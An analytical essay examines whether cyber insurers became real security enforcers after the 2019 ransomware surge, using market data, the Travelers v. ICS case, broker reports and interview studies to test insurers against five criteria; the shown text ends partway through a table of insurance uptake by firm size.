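# Did the ransomware crisis after 2019 make cyber insurers real security enforcers?

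## How an insurer can enforce security, and why few did before 2019

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems and from leaks of the data they hold. Insurers in the United States and London began selling it in the second half of the 1990s, and for about twenty years it was a small, growing and mostly profitable line of business. That changed with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays a ransom. Losses climbed after 2019, insurers raised prices steeply in 2021, and many began requiring security measures such as multifactor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. Scholars had argued for decades that insurers regulate behaviour through prices, conditions and services, a view called insurance as governance, and the ransomware crisis offers a chance to test it.

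### The policy and the crime

A cyber policy combines separate types of cover. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses: investigators, data restoration, income lost while systems are down, and often the ransom itself. Third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as customers whose records leaked, and the cost of defending their lawsuits. Liability to others shaped the product in America. In 2003 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data, and by 2007 another 33 states had followed, according to the market history in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), which was funded by the cyber insurer Coalition. Companies that suffered a breach now had to send notices and deal with lawsuits and regulators, so they bought cover against those costs.

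Ransomware is older than cyber insurance but took longer to become profitable. In the first known case, in 1989, the attacker scrambled medical researchers' files and demanded that they mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Bitcoin later let extortionists collect money remotely with little risk of arrest. From 2016, ransomware developers leased their software to "affiliates", who broke into networks and shared the proceeds with them. An intruder typically enters through a stolen password, an unpatched program or a weakly protected remote login, spreads through the network, encrypts the files and demands payment for the key. After more firms began keeping backups they could restore from, attackers turned to double extortion, in which they also steal data and threaten to publish it.

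The ransom can be a small part of what an attack costs. The Lansing Board of Water and Light, a Michigan utility, paid a $25,000 ransom in 2016, and its response and recovery cost $2.4 million.

Insurance changes the incentives of both victims and criminals. Moral hazard is the tendency of insured parties to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Third-party moral hazard is insurance's effect on outsiders, in this case criminals who attack more often or demand more because their victims are insured. Intruders have sometimes found a victim's insurance certificate on the network and could match their ransom demand to the coverage. An insurer can influence its customers through the terms of their policies, but it has no contract with the criminals.

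### The insurer's tools

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue catalogued the tools insurers can use to manage risk in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and in a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. Most of their examples come from cars, houses and factories, but the tools also apply to cyber insurance.

An insurer's first chance to influence security is underwriting, when it decides whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what terms. A cyber underwriter usually works from a questionnaire, sometimes adding a meeting, a site visit or an automated scan of the applicant's internet-facing systems. The underwriter can refuse a risky applicant or charge it more. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken a premium that varies with risk to a tax on carelessness, and they prefer it to a flat rule because each customer can weigh the discount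 against the cost of the precaution. Car insurers, for instance, often took 20% off the premium for owners who fitted an anti-theft tracking device.

An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Checking every customer is expensive, so an insurer can save money by accepting the answers on the application and investigating only customers who later claim. If a material answer was false, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Exclusions remove a kind of loss or a cause of loss, such as war, from the cover. In principle, they could remove losses that follow from neglect, such as a failure to install security patches.

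Insurers can also use terms that leave the customer with part of the loss, which should give the customer a reason to stay careful. Every policy has an overall limit, and a sublimit is a lower cap within it on what the insurer pays for one kind of loss. A deductible leaves the customer with the first part of a loss, and coinsurance leaves the customer with a fixed share of each loss. Whether such terms count as governing anyone is debatable, since a deductible is in a sense just insurance the customer did not get. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that objection is misleading because even small deductibles can change behaviour out of proportion to their size.

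Policies normally last a year, so the insurer can reconsider price and terms at each renewal. The customer can reconsider the insurer too.

Insurers use the last tool after an attack. They keep lists of approved lawyers, forensic investigators and recovery firms, and connect the victim with them within hours or days. This reduces the loss from that attack but does nothing to prevent the next one, unless the helpers also bargain the ransom down, as specialist negotiators do in kidnap-and-ransom insurance.

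### Whether prevention pays the insurer

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that self-interest can lead insurers to act as regulators. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money whenever a covered loss is prevented. Competition adds to this incentive, because an insurer that spots a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Insurers also see far more claims than any one customer does, so they should know better which precautions work. In workers' compensation, where the premium depends on the employer's accident record, Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms.

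Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, calls this claim the "regulation thesis", a term borrowed from two of its critics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Insurance weakens policyholders' motive to take care, and discounts, deductibles and conditions restore some of it. The critics argue that this only reduces a problem insurance created, and that an insurer acts as a regulator only if it brings losses below the level expected with no insurance at all.

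A hypothetical example shows how demanding that is. Suppose a security control costs a firm $50,000 a year and cuts its expected losses by $60,000. Without insurance, the firm buys the control. If a policy pays two-thirds of any loss, the firm keeps only $20,000 of the benefit and no longer buys it. If the insurer can observe the control and passes on its entire $40,000 saving as a discount, the firm buys the control again, but this only restores the security it would have had without insurance.

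To do better than that, the insurer must know something the firm does not, or correct another fault in the firm's incentives. Trout lists several such faults, including owners with too few assets to fear a lawsuit, overconfident managers and the hope of a government rescue, and expects insurers to help most where accidents are catastrophic. Cybersecurity may add another, because one firm's defences partly protect the firms connected to it. An insurer that covers all of them might therefore pay for protection that no single firm would buy. Woods and Moore raise this possibility in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), but note that none of the nine underwriters they interviewed at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had mentioned it.

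They also give everyday reasons why cyber insurers gain little from prevention. Most controls cost far more than any discount the insurer could offer. Prevented attacks are hard to count, and security vendors, unlike makers of fire doors, have not shown that their products reduce losses. Brokers earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to negotiate for broad cover with few obligations than for a lower price with many. Earlier research by Woods and a colleague found brokers steering applicants towards whichever insurer asked the least.

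The payment card companies avoided a similar problem by writing one security standard together and requiring every merchant to follow it. Woods and Moore think insurers that tried the same would probably violate competition law.

### Five tests of a real enforcer

Security advice, questionnaires and discounts can all exist without changing anything, so the word "enforcer" needs a stricter meaning. An insurer is a real enforcer of security if it passes five tests:

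1. It sets a condition: cover, or the price of cover, depends on a named security measure.
2. It checks compliance, and does not simply take the customer's word.
3. It penalises failure, by refusing cover, charging more or declining a claim.
4. It reduces losses, compared with what would have happened without its demands.
5. It keeps the condition when competition returns.

The fourth test repeats the baseline problem and is the hardest to settle with data. The fifth is there because insurance moves in cycles. In a hard market, prices rise, terms are strict, and capacity (the amount of cover insurers are willing to sell) is scarce. In a soft market, prices fall, terms loosen and capacity is plentiful. An insurer can ask a great deal of a customer who can't get cover elsewhere, but its demands then are little guide to what it will ask three years later.

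### The record before 2019

The first cyber insurers tried to enforce security. When the American insurer AIG launched its internet liability policy in 1997, it cut the annual premium from $2,500 to $1,875 for websites that passed a security audit. By 2000 the insurer Hiscox was reportedly examining applicants' internal systems and those of their internet providers. J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers announced in 2001 that customers running Microsoft's Windows NT would pay 5 to 15% more, based on about 400 security assessments by its staff at small and midsize firms. Mauro and Grossman, who collect these cases, read them as experiments by insurers who had little data and were not sure which measures mattered. Even so, these insurers named a measure, checked for it and charged more when it was missing, which meets the first three tests.

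This early enforcement did not last, and it had failed the fifth test before ransomware became a business. Richard Betterley's annual market surveys from 2001 to 2004 recorded a brief rise in the number of insurers requiring assessments, then a rapid fall. Customers disliked long, intrusive assessments and resisted security rules that disrupted their business. Verifying that a customer had followed the rules before paying a claim would have been costly and would have harmed customer relations. Insurers could not show that the effort improved their underwriting results, so they dropped it.

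Low claims costs may explain why insurers didn't hurry to bring the inspectors back. The loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums earned over the same period, was 48% for standalone American cyber policies in 2015, compared with 69.3% for commercial property and casualty insurance generally. In 2017, the year of the enormously destructive NotPetya attack, the cyber ratio was 32.4%. Trout takes these figures as a sign that insurers priced the total risk well, but grants that they are little evidence of whether each customer paid the right price.

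At a US Senate hearing in 2015, Ola Sage, who ran a small business, testified that her firm had spent the year adopting the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The firm's insurance renewal form had no place to report this. Its questions were whether network security had changed and, if so, whether there had been a breach. The firm's revenue had grown, and its premium rose by 12%.

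A large share of insurers also set prices without regard to the customer's defences, though accounts of the exact share conflict. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Mauro and Grossman report that only 35% of those formulas took security into account, while Woods and Moore report that 45% did not, which would mean that 55% did. Mauro and Grossman add that most of the formulas that did consider security used generic risk categories.

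The Lloyd's underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed described minimal screening of applicants. For larger clients, brokers often replaced the questionnaire with a meeting or phone call, in which some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. Discounts reflected a general impression of the applicant; another underwriter said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs". Contracts rarely imposed security obligations. The known exception was Columbia Casualty, which refused to cover a breach at Cottage Health because Cottage Health had left systems on their factory settings and run software too old to patch, contrary to what it had stated in its application. It was the first case of its kind, and the common reaction in the trade was that someone should have negotiated those terms out of the policy. Nine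 interviews are a small sample, but the earlier studies Woods and Moore review, from Sweden and the United States, mostly agree with them.

A larger study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reached much the same conclusion. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) drew on 53 interviews with insurers, security firms, officials and customers, and found that most of the market had used neither financial incentives nor security obligations to improve policyholders' practices. Insurers said they felt unable to decline claims or refuse renewals even where the customer had been negligent. Their security checks could range from four questions for a very small business to site visits for a company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms. The interviews ran from July 2020 to January 2021,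 so the finding also covers part of the period after 2019, when ransomware losses were already mounting.

MacColl and colleagues did find exceptions. One retailer's head of security credited an insurer with spotting a weakness in how the company retained data. The American insurer Corvus reported that scanning for the openings ransomware gangs exploit had cut its ransomware claims by 65% between April and September 2020. But that is the company's own figure and covers only half a year, and MacColl and colleagues found no strong evidence that scans in general led customers to fix anything.

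Insurers also offered training, monitoring and other security services alongside the policy. In the book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), which is based on interviews, observation and industry documents, Talesh concludes that these services were largely symbolic because they reassured buyers and the public without making data much safer. By contrast, all nine of Woods and Moore's underwriters thought that help after an incident reduced losses, and it was the only service that both insurers and customers clearly wanted.

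Few underwriters seem to have been content with asking so little. Many of those who spoke to Woods and Moore were hoping for a hard market, because only then could they ask tougher questions.

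## How insurers tightened their terms, and what happened when prices fell

The hard market that those underwriters wanted began in 2020. The loss ratio on stand-alone American cyber policies, which insurers sell separately from wider business policies, rose from about 47% in 2019 to 72.8% in 2020, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021). A loss ratio leaves out salaries, commissions and other overheads. The reinsurance broker Aon added those costs and found that insurers had spent 100.1% of their stand-alone premiums, according to Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*.

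Insurers received about 5.6 claims for every 100 policies in 2020, much the same as in 2019, but the average claim grew by about half, from $48,709 to $74,354. Aon attributed the increase mainly to ransomware. Loss ratios varied widely among insurers. Zurich's was 46.7% on stand-alone cyber policies, while the worst 5% of American cyber insurers had ratios of about 138% or more.

Insurers were partly to blame. Eduard Alpin, chief actuary at the cyber insurance firm Resilience, told Actuarial Review that in the preceding soft market, underwriters often received a company's name and a request for a quote, but no application.

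### Higher prices for less cover

Insurers raised prices first. American cyber rates had fallen every quarter from late 2016 to late 2018 and edged up in 2019. They rose by 11.1% in the last quarter of 2020 and by 18% in the first quarter of 2021. The increases were much larger in the first quarter of 2022, when the insurer Axis raised its rates by almost 70% on average and by well over 100% for some customers (Dumaual and Rupawala, 2022). By then, the loss ratio on stand-alone cyber policies had come down to 65.4% for 2021.

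If a careful firm and a careless one both pay 70% more for insurance, neither has a new reason to improve its security. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tested whether premiums varied with security, using records from one of the largest American insurance brokers for policies sold between 2019 and 2022. Among small firms, security scores from outside vendors made no meaningful difference to the premium. Insurers seem to have controlled their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover, especially for large firms. Ning's results appear in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own research body.

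Insurers capped cover at much lower amounts. Jack Kudale, who ran the cyber insurer Cowbell, said in 2021 that insurers who used to offer $10 million of cover were now offering $5 million. Some insurers stopped covering schools and local governments, which often had old systems and few security staff. Public bodies that did find cover sometimes paid double the previous year's price. Other insurers declined to renew some policies or took no new customers in certain industries. In February 2022 Munich Re's chairman, Joachim Wenning, said there was "no question" that capacity had shrunk.

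Insurers also restricted cover for ransomware specifically. Alpin cited AIG, which had begun to apply a 50% sublimit to any cyber event involving a ransom demand, and described coinsurance that made the customer bear half of any ransomware loss. In May 2021 the French insurer AXA said it would stop covering ransom payments for customers in France.

If a firm had a $10 million policy with both of AIG's kinds of restriction, and no deductible applied, coinsurance would cut the insurer's payment on a $6 million ransomware loss to $3 million, where it would once have paid the full amount. On a $12 million loss, the insurer's half would be $6 million, but the sublimit would cap its payment at $5 million, leaving the firm to bear the other $7 million.

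Terms like these give a firm a strong reason to avoid an attack, but they don't specify how. They also protect the insurer even if the firm does nothing to prevent one. They are therefore weak evidence of enforcement, which requires a named security measure.

### The controls insurers required

Insurers named multi-factor authentication more often than any other measure. Risk Placement Services, an American wholesale broker, reported that nearly all cyber insurers had begun requiring it within a single year, according to Insurance Insider US's *RPS*. Farella Braun + Martel's *Using Multi-Factor Authentication as a Prerequisite to Cyber Liability Coverage* (2022) notes that more insurers adopted the rule after the May 2021 attack that shut Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for several days.

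Insurers also looked for endpoint monitoring and tested backups. These controls and MFA address different stages of an attack. MFA can stop an intruder who has only a stolen password. Endpoint monitoring software watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder who is already inside, so that staff or an outside team can intervene before encryption starts. Backups allow the victim to restore its files without buying the decryption key, if the intruder can't reach them and someone has checked that they work.

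Insurers could turn away applicants without these controls. Pain and Romanosky give two examples from Allianz, which refused a financial firm with inadequate endpoint and network protection, and an airport that had no MFA for remote access, weak backup management and little control over its suppliers.

In confidential interviews with two insurance scholars between late 2019 and mid-2022, underwriters said that customers could easily meet the MFA requirement by switching on a feature of software they already had. People who run the systems find it more of a burden. When Kaseya, which sells IT management software, asked 1,132 IT professionals in 2026 which security practice caused the most friction, 36% named MFA, twice the share of the next answer (Hinton, 2026, *The Control Cyber Insurers Expect Is The One IT Teams Find Hardest*). MFA affects every employee who logs in, and someone has to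 handle the exceptions and requests for help.

### How insurers checked

Most insurers checked security by asking about it. In *Multi Factor Authentication (MFA) and the evolving world of cyber security*, Pen Underwriting, a British agency that arranges cover on behalf of insurers, told brokers during the hard market that it expected proof of serious security but would accept a quick "Yes" or "No" on its website.

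Ning's study suggests that large American applicants and their insurers relied on much the same method. In 2021 and 2022, at the height of the hard market, a firm's own answers about its security helped predict whether it obtained cover, but its score from an outside security vendor did not. Such scores can be better predictors of future claims. The data cover only one broker's clients, and Ning notes that smaller insurers often had no access to the scores. Still, the finding counts against the view that the hard market brought back the inspectors of the 1990s.

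External scans can find open connections, known software flaws and signs of infection, but they generally cannot show whether every administrator uses MFA or whether last month's backup could be restored. The insurer needs information from inside the company to check those things.

The remaining check comes after an attack, when investigators find out which security measures were actually in place. Travelers v. International Control Services (2022) is the best-known case of an insurer seeking to cancel a policy after an attack because of an answer about MFA.

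In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, signed an application to the insurer Travelers and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The $1 million policy took effect on 4 April. In May, ransomware struck ICS, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). The attack hit a server that lacked MFA.

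On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy, or treat it as though it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth, as Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported. The court never had to decide that argument, because on 26 August the two companies jointly asked it to declare the policy void from the beginning, with no cover for any past, present or future claim. Each side paid its own costs, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and the court entered the order on 30 August.

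Bortnick and Meer, in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, describe the case as limited to its facts. The parties agreed on the outcome, so it offers little guidance on how a contested case would end. Bortnick and Meer still advise applicants to keep evidence of every security measure they claim, and insurers to ask specifically whether MFA covers email, remote access, servers and administrators' accounts.

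Travelers imposed a penalty, so the case meets the third test of an enforcer, but it does poorly on the second. Travelers says it learned only after the attack that the answer was wrong. By then it was too late to protect ICS, though the discovery could still save Travelers money. The threat of cancellation might make other applicants more careful, but only if they understand the question and expect someone to check.

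A truthful answer can also mislead. Travelers later described a manufacturer that required MFA on every account and still lost £150,000. The firm accepted codes sent by text message, and an attacker intercepted the finance chief's login, captured the credentials and sent fraudulent transfers. Hinton (2026) points out in *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* that this firm could have ticked "yes" on the standard form.

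### What competition lets an insurer demand

An insurer in a competitive market can demand a security control only if the customer saves more on the premium than the control costs, or if rival insurers demand it too. Otherwise the customer will switch to a less demanding insurer, which its broker can find.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer can profitably cover a firm for $40,000 a year. Either MFA or round-the-clock monitoring would reduce the insurer's expected costs by $12,000, and the insurer would pass the whole saving on to the firm. MFA costs the firm $8,000 a year to run, and monitoring costs $30,000. For simplicity, the example leaves out any benefit to the firm from avoiding uninsured losses.

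| What the insurer requires | Premium | Cost of the control | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| MFA | $28,000 | $8,000 | $36,000 |
| Monitoring | $28,000 | $30,000 | $58,000 |

An insurer that requires MFA beats a rival that requires nothing, but one that requires monitoring loses the customer, even though monitoring prevents as many losses as MFA. Pain and Romanosky argue that a $10,000 saving on a policy that covers only $100,000 is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend $100,000 on security.

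Now suppose capacity is scarce and the undemanding rival has left the market. The firm has to pay $58,000 or go without insurance. If it needs cover to keep a large contract, it might pay as much as $75,000 in all. The insurer can then require the monitoring and also raise the premium from $28,000 to $45,000. That is roughly what happened in 2021, when customers paid more, received less cover and had to improve their security to get it.

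The same demand works if every insurer makes it, but this is fragile. Suppose they all require monitoring and charge $28,000. One of them could drop the requirement and charge $50,000, which is $10,000 more than it needs, and the customer would still save $8,000 by not having to pay for monitoring. The competition-law problem that Woods and Moore raised makes it hard for insurers to prevent this by agreeing on a common standard. So once capacity returns, insurers will probably give up expensive requirements before cheap ones.

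### Prices fall and cover widens

Capacity returned, and American cyber prices fell for eight straight quarters through the first quarter of 2026, according to the rating agency AM Best, cited in Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Over the same period, claims costs started to rise again. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance as a whole rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, its first year above 50% since the ransomware surge. The closest comparison for 2020 is Aon's figure of 67%, since the 72.8% figure covered only stand-alone policies.

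Insurers raised prices when losses rose in 2021, but this time prices kept falling even as losses rose. The association of American state insurance regulators called this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026).

The higher loss ratio does not by itself show that insurers had stopped caring about security. If prices fall by 8% and claims costs stay the same, a ratio of 48.7% rises to 53% even if customers are just as safe as before. Claims costs did rise in 2025, but AM Best highlighted third-party claims, such as lawsuits over leaked data, which MFA requirements address only indirectly.

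Insurers reversed many of their restrictions on cover. In early 2026 one insurance executive told Leader's Edge (2026) that some insurers would restore a policy's full limit after a loss within the same year, which "you would never dream of offering" a couple of years before. British insurers that had once paid for 90 or 180 days of lost income after an attack now offered 365, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber insurers question whether the soft market is sustainable*. But some restrictions remained, and Snape (2026), in *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warns that low premiums can hide exclusions and sublimits that matter to businesses dependent on outside technology suppliers.

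### Did the MFA requirement survive?

The insurers who spoke to the two scholars already suspected that the MFA requirement was unlikely to outlast the hard market.

Ian Summerfield, head of cyber at Pen Underwriting, says in *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline* that this has begun to happen. He writes that requirements once thought essential, including MFA, "are no longer being stipulated in some quarters". Brokers had also told Pen that some insurers had cut their questions so far that the answers were of little use. He was writing roughly two years after price rises began to tail off, so probably in 2024 or 2025, and was mainly concerned with small and midsize British businesses.

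Pen has an interest in this argument because it competes with the insurers that Summerfield criticises, and part of the evidence is what brokers told it about them. Pen has also competed for business by doubling its maximum cover to £10 million for policies starting from 1 July 2026, reducing prices for some sizes of firm and simplifying its application questions, according to Insurance Times. Simpler questions are not necessarily worse, but Pen's rivals could say the same about theirs. Scott Davies, an underwriter at Dual UK, gives some support to Summerfield's account. He says in Insurance Post's *Soft cyber market eroding underwriting discipline* that underwriters avoid questioning clients too closely in case they lose the business.

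S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* (2026) takes the opposite view of the market as a whole. It lists the enforcement of "robust cybersecurity requirements" among the reasons why most cyber insurers were still profitable after more than two years of falling prices. As a credit rating agency, S&P doesn't compete for policyholders, but it earns fees from insurers it rates. Neither S&P nor Summerfield counts how many insurers require which measures. The two claims are compatible, because most insurers could have kept the requirement while some of those competing for small British customers dropped it.

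Evidence from autumn 2026 mostly favours S&P. In October Hinton still described MFA as one of the first things cyber insurers look for, and quoted the broker Marsh's statement that certain controls have become "a minimum requirement of insurers". In Kaseya's survey, compliance or insurance rules prompted security spending as often as attacks did. Marsh and Kaseya both benefit if customers believe that controls are compulsory, so their evidence is not conclusive. But the prediction looks wrong so far for the market as a whole, though it seems to have been at least partly right for small businesses in Britain.

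Insurers may not deserve much credit for this. By August 2025, between 90% and 100% of the organisations using Marsh's application tool were answering "yes" on MFA, and Marsh concluded that MFA no longer did much to separate good risks from bad ones. An insurer loses almost no business by keeping a requirement that nearly every applicant already meets, or says it meets, so competition puts little pressure on it to drop the requirement. Dropping it may also change little, because few customers are likely to remove a system that their staff have learned to use.

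Asking for better MFA would demand more of applicants. In a paper that Hinton reported in October 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law urges underwriters to ask whether an applicant's MFA resists phishing and which accounts it protects. Methods such as physical security keys are designed to defeat the kind of attack that caught the manufacturer that used text-message codes. They also cost more to introduce than the minimum needed to tick the MFA box on an application, and the first insurer to insist on them risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

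That risk may be shrinking as prices stop falling. The broker Lockton measured a fall of only 0.5% in the median American cyber rate in the first quarter of 2026 and expected prices to be flat or up to 5% higher in the following quarter. It reported that underwriters were paying more attention to the strength of a customer's controls and less to keeping the customer. Another broker, Brown & Brown, also reported in *2026 Market Trends* that underwriters were tightening requirements in targeted areas, although the market as a whole had not hardened. In September, however, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that American prices were still going down.

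## Whether the required controls made policyholders safer

Nearly every firm that applies for cyber insurance now says it uses MFA. But insurers pass the fourth test of an enforcer only if their demands reduced losses. The most visible improvement after 2020 was in insurers' own loss ratios, which are poor evidence of better security.

### What the loss ratio leaves out

American premiums for stand-alone cyber policies nearly doubled in 2021, from $1.64 billion to $3.15 billion. The loss ratio fell from 72.5% to 65.4%, which Dumaual and Rupawala thought might mean that insurers were becoming more disciplined.

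But 72.5% of $1.64 billion in premiums is about $1.2 billion, and 65.4% of $3.15 billion is about $2.1 billion. By this rough calculation, claims costs rose by 73% in the year the ratio improved. The ratio fell only because premiums rose faster, by 92%.

The calculation overstates the increase because it applies loss ratios, which are based on earned premium, to totals of written premium. An insurer records the whole premium as written when it sells a policy, but earns it month by month. A one-year policy that costs $12,000 and starts on 1 October adds $12,000 to that year's written premium but only $3,000 to its earned premium. If insurers sold policies evenly through 2020 and 2021, they earned about $2.4 billion in premium in 2021 and had about $1.6 billion in claims. Those claims are still a third higher than the 2020 estimate, which is itself too high if premiums were already growing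 that year.

Insurers may also have sold more policies, which would have led to more claims even if each customer was as safe as before. Joachim Wenning of Munich Re said that his company's growth in cyber premiums came from higher rates rather than an expansion of the business, but his statement covers only one company. The calculation therefore shows that insurers could improve their results through price alone, whatever happened to security, but it doesn't show that customers became less safe.

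### What firms did to get cover

Interviews give a better idea of what changed. For *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 65 people with experience of the British market between September 2021 and February 2022, when the market was very hard, and then discussed the results with another 31 people at a workshop. Participants said insurers clearly required more security than before to sell a policy, and one underwriter could list the controls without notes. Another said the aim was to force minimum standards up "so that the losses come down". Mott and colleagues conclude that their study supports the theory of insurance as governance.

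I would be more cautious about how much of the theory it supports.

The interviews are evidence that insurers demanded more of policyholders, but the study did not measure attacks or losses. Of the 65 interviewees, 30 worked in the insurance industry and seven for organisations that bought cover. Only one agreed to talk about being the victim of a ransomware attack.

Some interviews also show how a control can exist on a form and fail in practice. One insurer accepted only clients with backup procedures, but one of those clients had not made a backup for 18 months. Another firm truthfully told its insurer that it had endpoint monitoring everywhere. When consultants tested it, they ran a well-known password-stealing program on a server, because nobody had switched the monitoring software from learning mode to blocking mode. An incident responder told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable security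 assessment would be hard to do for less than £15,000, and that most organisations' policies cost little more than that.

Surveys suggest that buyers responded to insurers' demands. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by Sophos, a security company, in which 76% of firms said they had invested more in security to apply for cyber insurance. In a survey by Delinea, another security company, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies sell such products, and a firm can spend more on security without becoming harder to break into. Still, the Sophos respondents named insurance as a reason for their spending, which is more direct evidence of insurers' influence than any loss ratio.

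### Which controls go with fewer claims

The broker Marsh has tried to link controls to results by comparing clients' answers to its security questionnaire with their claims. According to its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with endpoint monitoring was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Firms whose MFA resisted phishing had a 9% lower likelihood than firms with weaker MFA.

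These are correlations, so they don't establish that the controls prevented attacks. Rehearsals, for example, prepare staff to respond after an intruder gets in, so it's not obvious why they would keep the intruder out. Marsh suggests that planning encourages good security habits more generally, but it is just as plausible that well-run firms both hold rehearsals and do many other things that prevent attacks.

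An earlier analysis by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan (2023), raised doubts about whether insurers had chosen the right controls. Insurers had most often recommended endpoint monitoring, MFA and tight limits on administrators' accounts. But automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and operating systems, had by far the strongest link to a lower chance of a cyber incident. Organisations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have one. Computer Weekly listed MFA among the less effective controls in the analysis.

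MFA may still work. By 2025, almost every firm in the data had it, so there were few firms without it to compare them with, and even a very effective control can show little connection with claims under those conditions.

### Improvement, selection or trend

If insured firms have fewer attacks than before, insurers may have caused the improvement, they may have dropped riskier customers, or firms may have been improving their security anyway. An insurer's claims records can look the same in all three cases.

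In a hypothetical market of 100 firms, 60 are careful, and each has a 2% chance of a successful attack per year. The other 40 are careless, and each has a 6% chance. At first, one insurer covers them all.

| What happens | Firms insured | Expected attacks per 100 insured firms | Expected attacks on all 100 firms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| The insurer drops the careless firms | 60 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
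| The insurer makes the careless firms improve | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The careless firms improve on their own | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Insurers did select their clients, though not always on the basis of security. One broker told Mott and colleagues that public bodies were of no interest "even with good security". Another said that new clients in certain sectors had found it almost impossible to get cover even when they were "best in class". Refusing such clients may improve an insurer's results, but it gives the clients no reason to improve their defences.

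Dingchen Ning's study of American broker data makes it less likely that insurers simply ended up with the safest firms. As Pain and Romanosky report, firms with past incidents or worse external security scores were more likely to buy insurance. Ning also found no evidence that firms became riskier after buying it, which counts against ordinary moral hazard but does not show that they became safer.

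Insurers may also have been following an existing trend. Mott and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2021 showing that awareness of ransomware had already led organisations to improve their security, especially their backups. A firm that saw a competitor shut down for two weeks had a reason to buy better security whether or not an underwriter asked for it.

Comparing insured and uninsured firms could help separate these explanations, but simple comparisons can mislead. In a 2022 Sophos survey of 5,600 professionals at midsize organisations, 89% of organisations recently hit by ransomware had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of those not recently hit. Victims may have bought insurance after the attack, criminals may have preferred insured targets, or vulnerable firms may have been keener to buy it.

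*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, cites a more encouraging survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by around 70% over four years at insured firms and by 250% across the economy. These figures at least compare insured firms with a wider group. But firms that buy insurance may differ from others in size, industry and security staff, so their losses might have grown more slowly even without insurance.

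Insurers probably sped up the adoption of some controls, particularly MFA, but the evidence that this reduced losses is much weaker.

### What insurers did not ask, and whom they did not reach

*Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared 68 application forms from Britain, the United States and Australia with three well-known security standards. The forms dated from 2016 to 2023 and averaged 26 security questions, although some had fewer than five and one had 168.

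Almost all the forms (97%) had questions about at least one kind of protective measure, but far fewer covered what would happen if protection failed. About 81% had no questions on response and 96% had none on recovery, as the US standards agency's framework defines those areas. Sixty percent had none on managing security incidents, as defined in an international standard. Many forms had a question about whether the applicant had software to detect intruders, but none covered in detail how it worked.

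The figure for recovery sounds worse than it is, partly because the framework counts backups as protection. A form could ask detailed questions about backups and still score nothing on recovery, which includes planning how to restore the business. More than half of the forms also predate 2020, and insurers could ask further questions in a meeting or a separate ransomware questionnaire. Insurers that provide their own response teams may see less need to ask about the applicant's. Even so, most forms left out response planning, one of the controls that Marsh later linked to fewer claims.

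Customers also did not use some of the help insurers offered. In a survey by the insurer QBE, which Pain and Romanosky cite, 32.5% of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their cyber policy. Others may know about the services but avoid them because they worry that revealing a weakness will raise their premium or that fixing it will disrupt their business. This fits Talesh's conclusion that such services were largely symbolic. His criticism applies less clearly to controls that insurers require before selling a policy, because a firm that turns on MFA has made a real change to its security, even if only to satisfy an underwriter.

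An insurer's requirements also have no direct effect on firms that don't buy insurance. Pain and Romanosky give these estimates of how many firms in North America and Europe buy cyber cover:

| Annual revenue | Share buying cyber insurance |
|---|---:|
| Above $1 billion | 60–70% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
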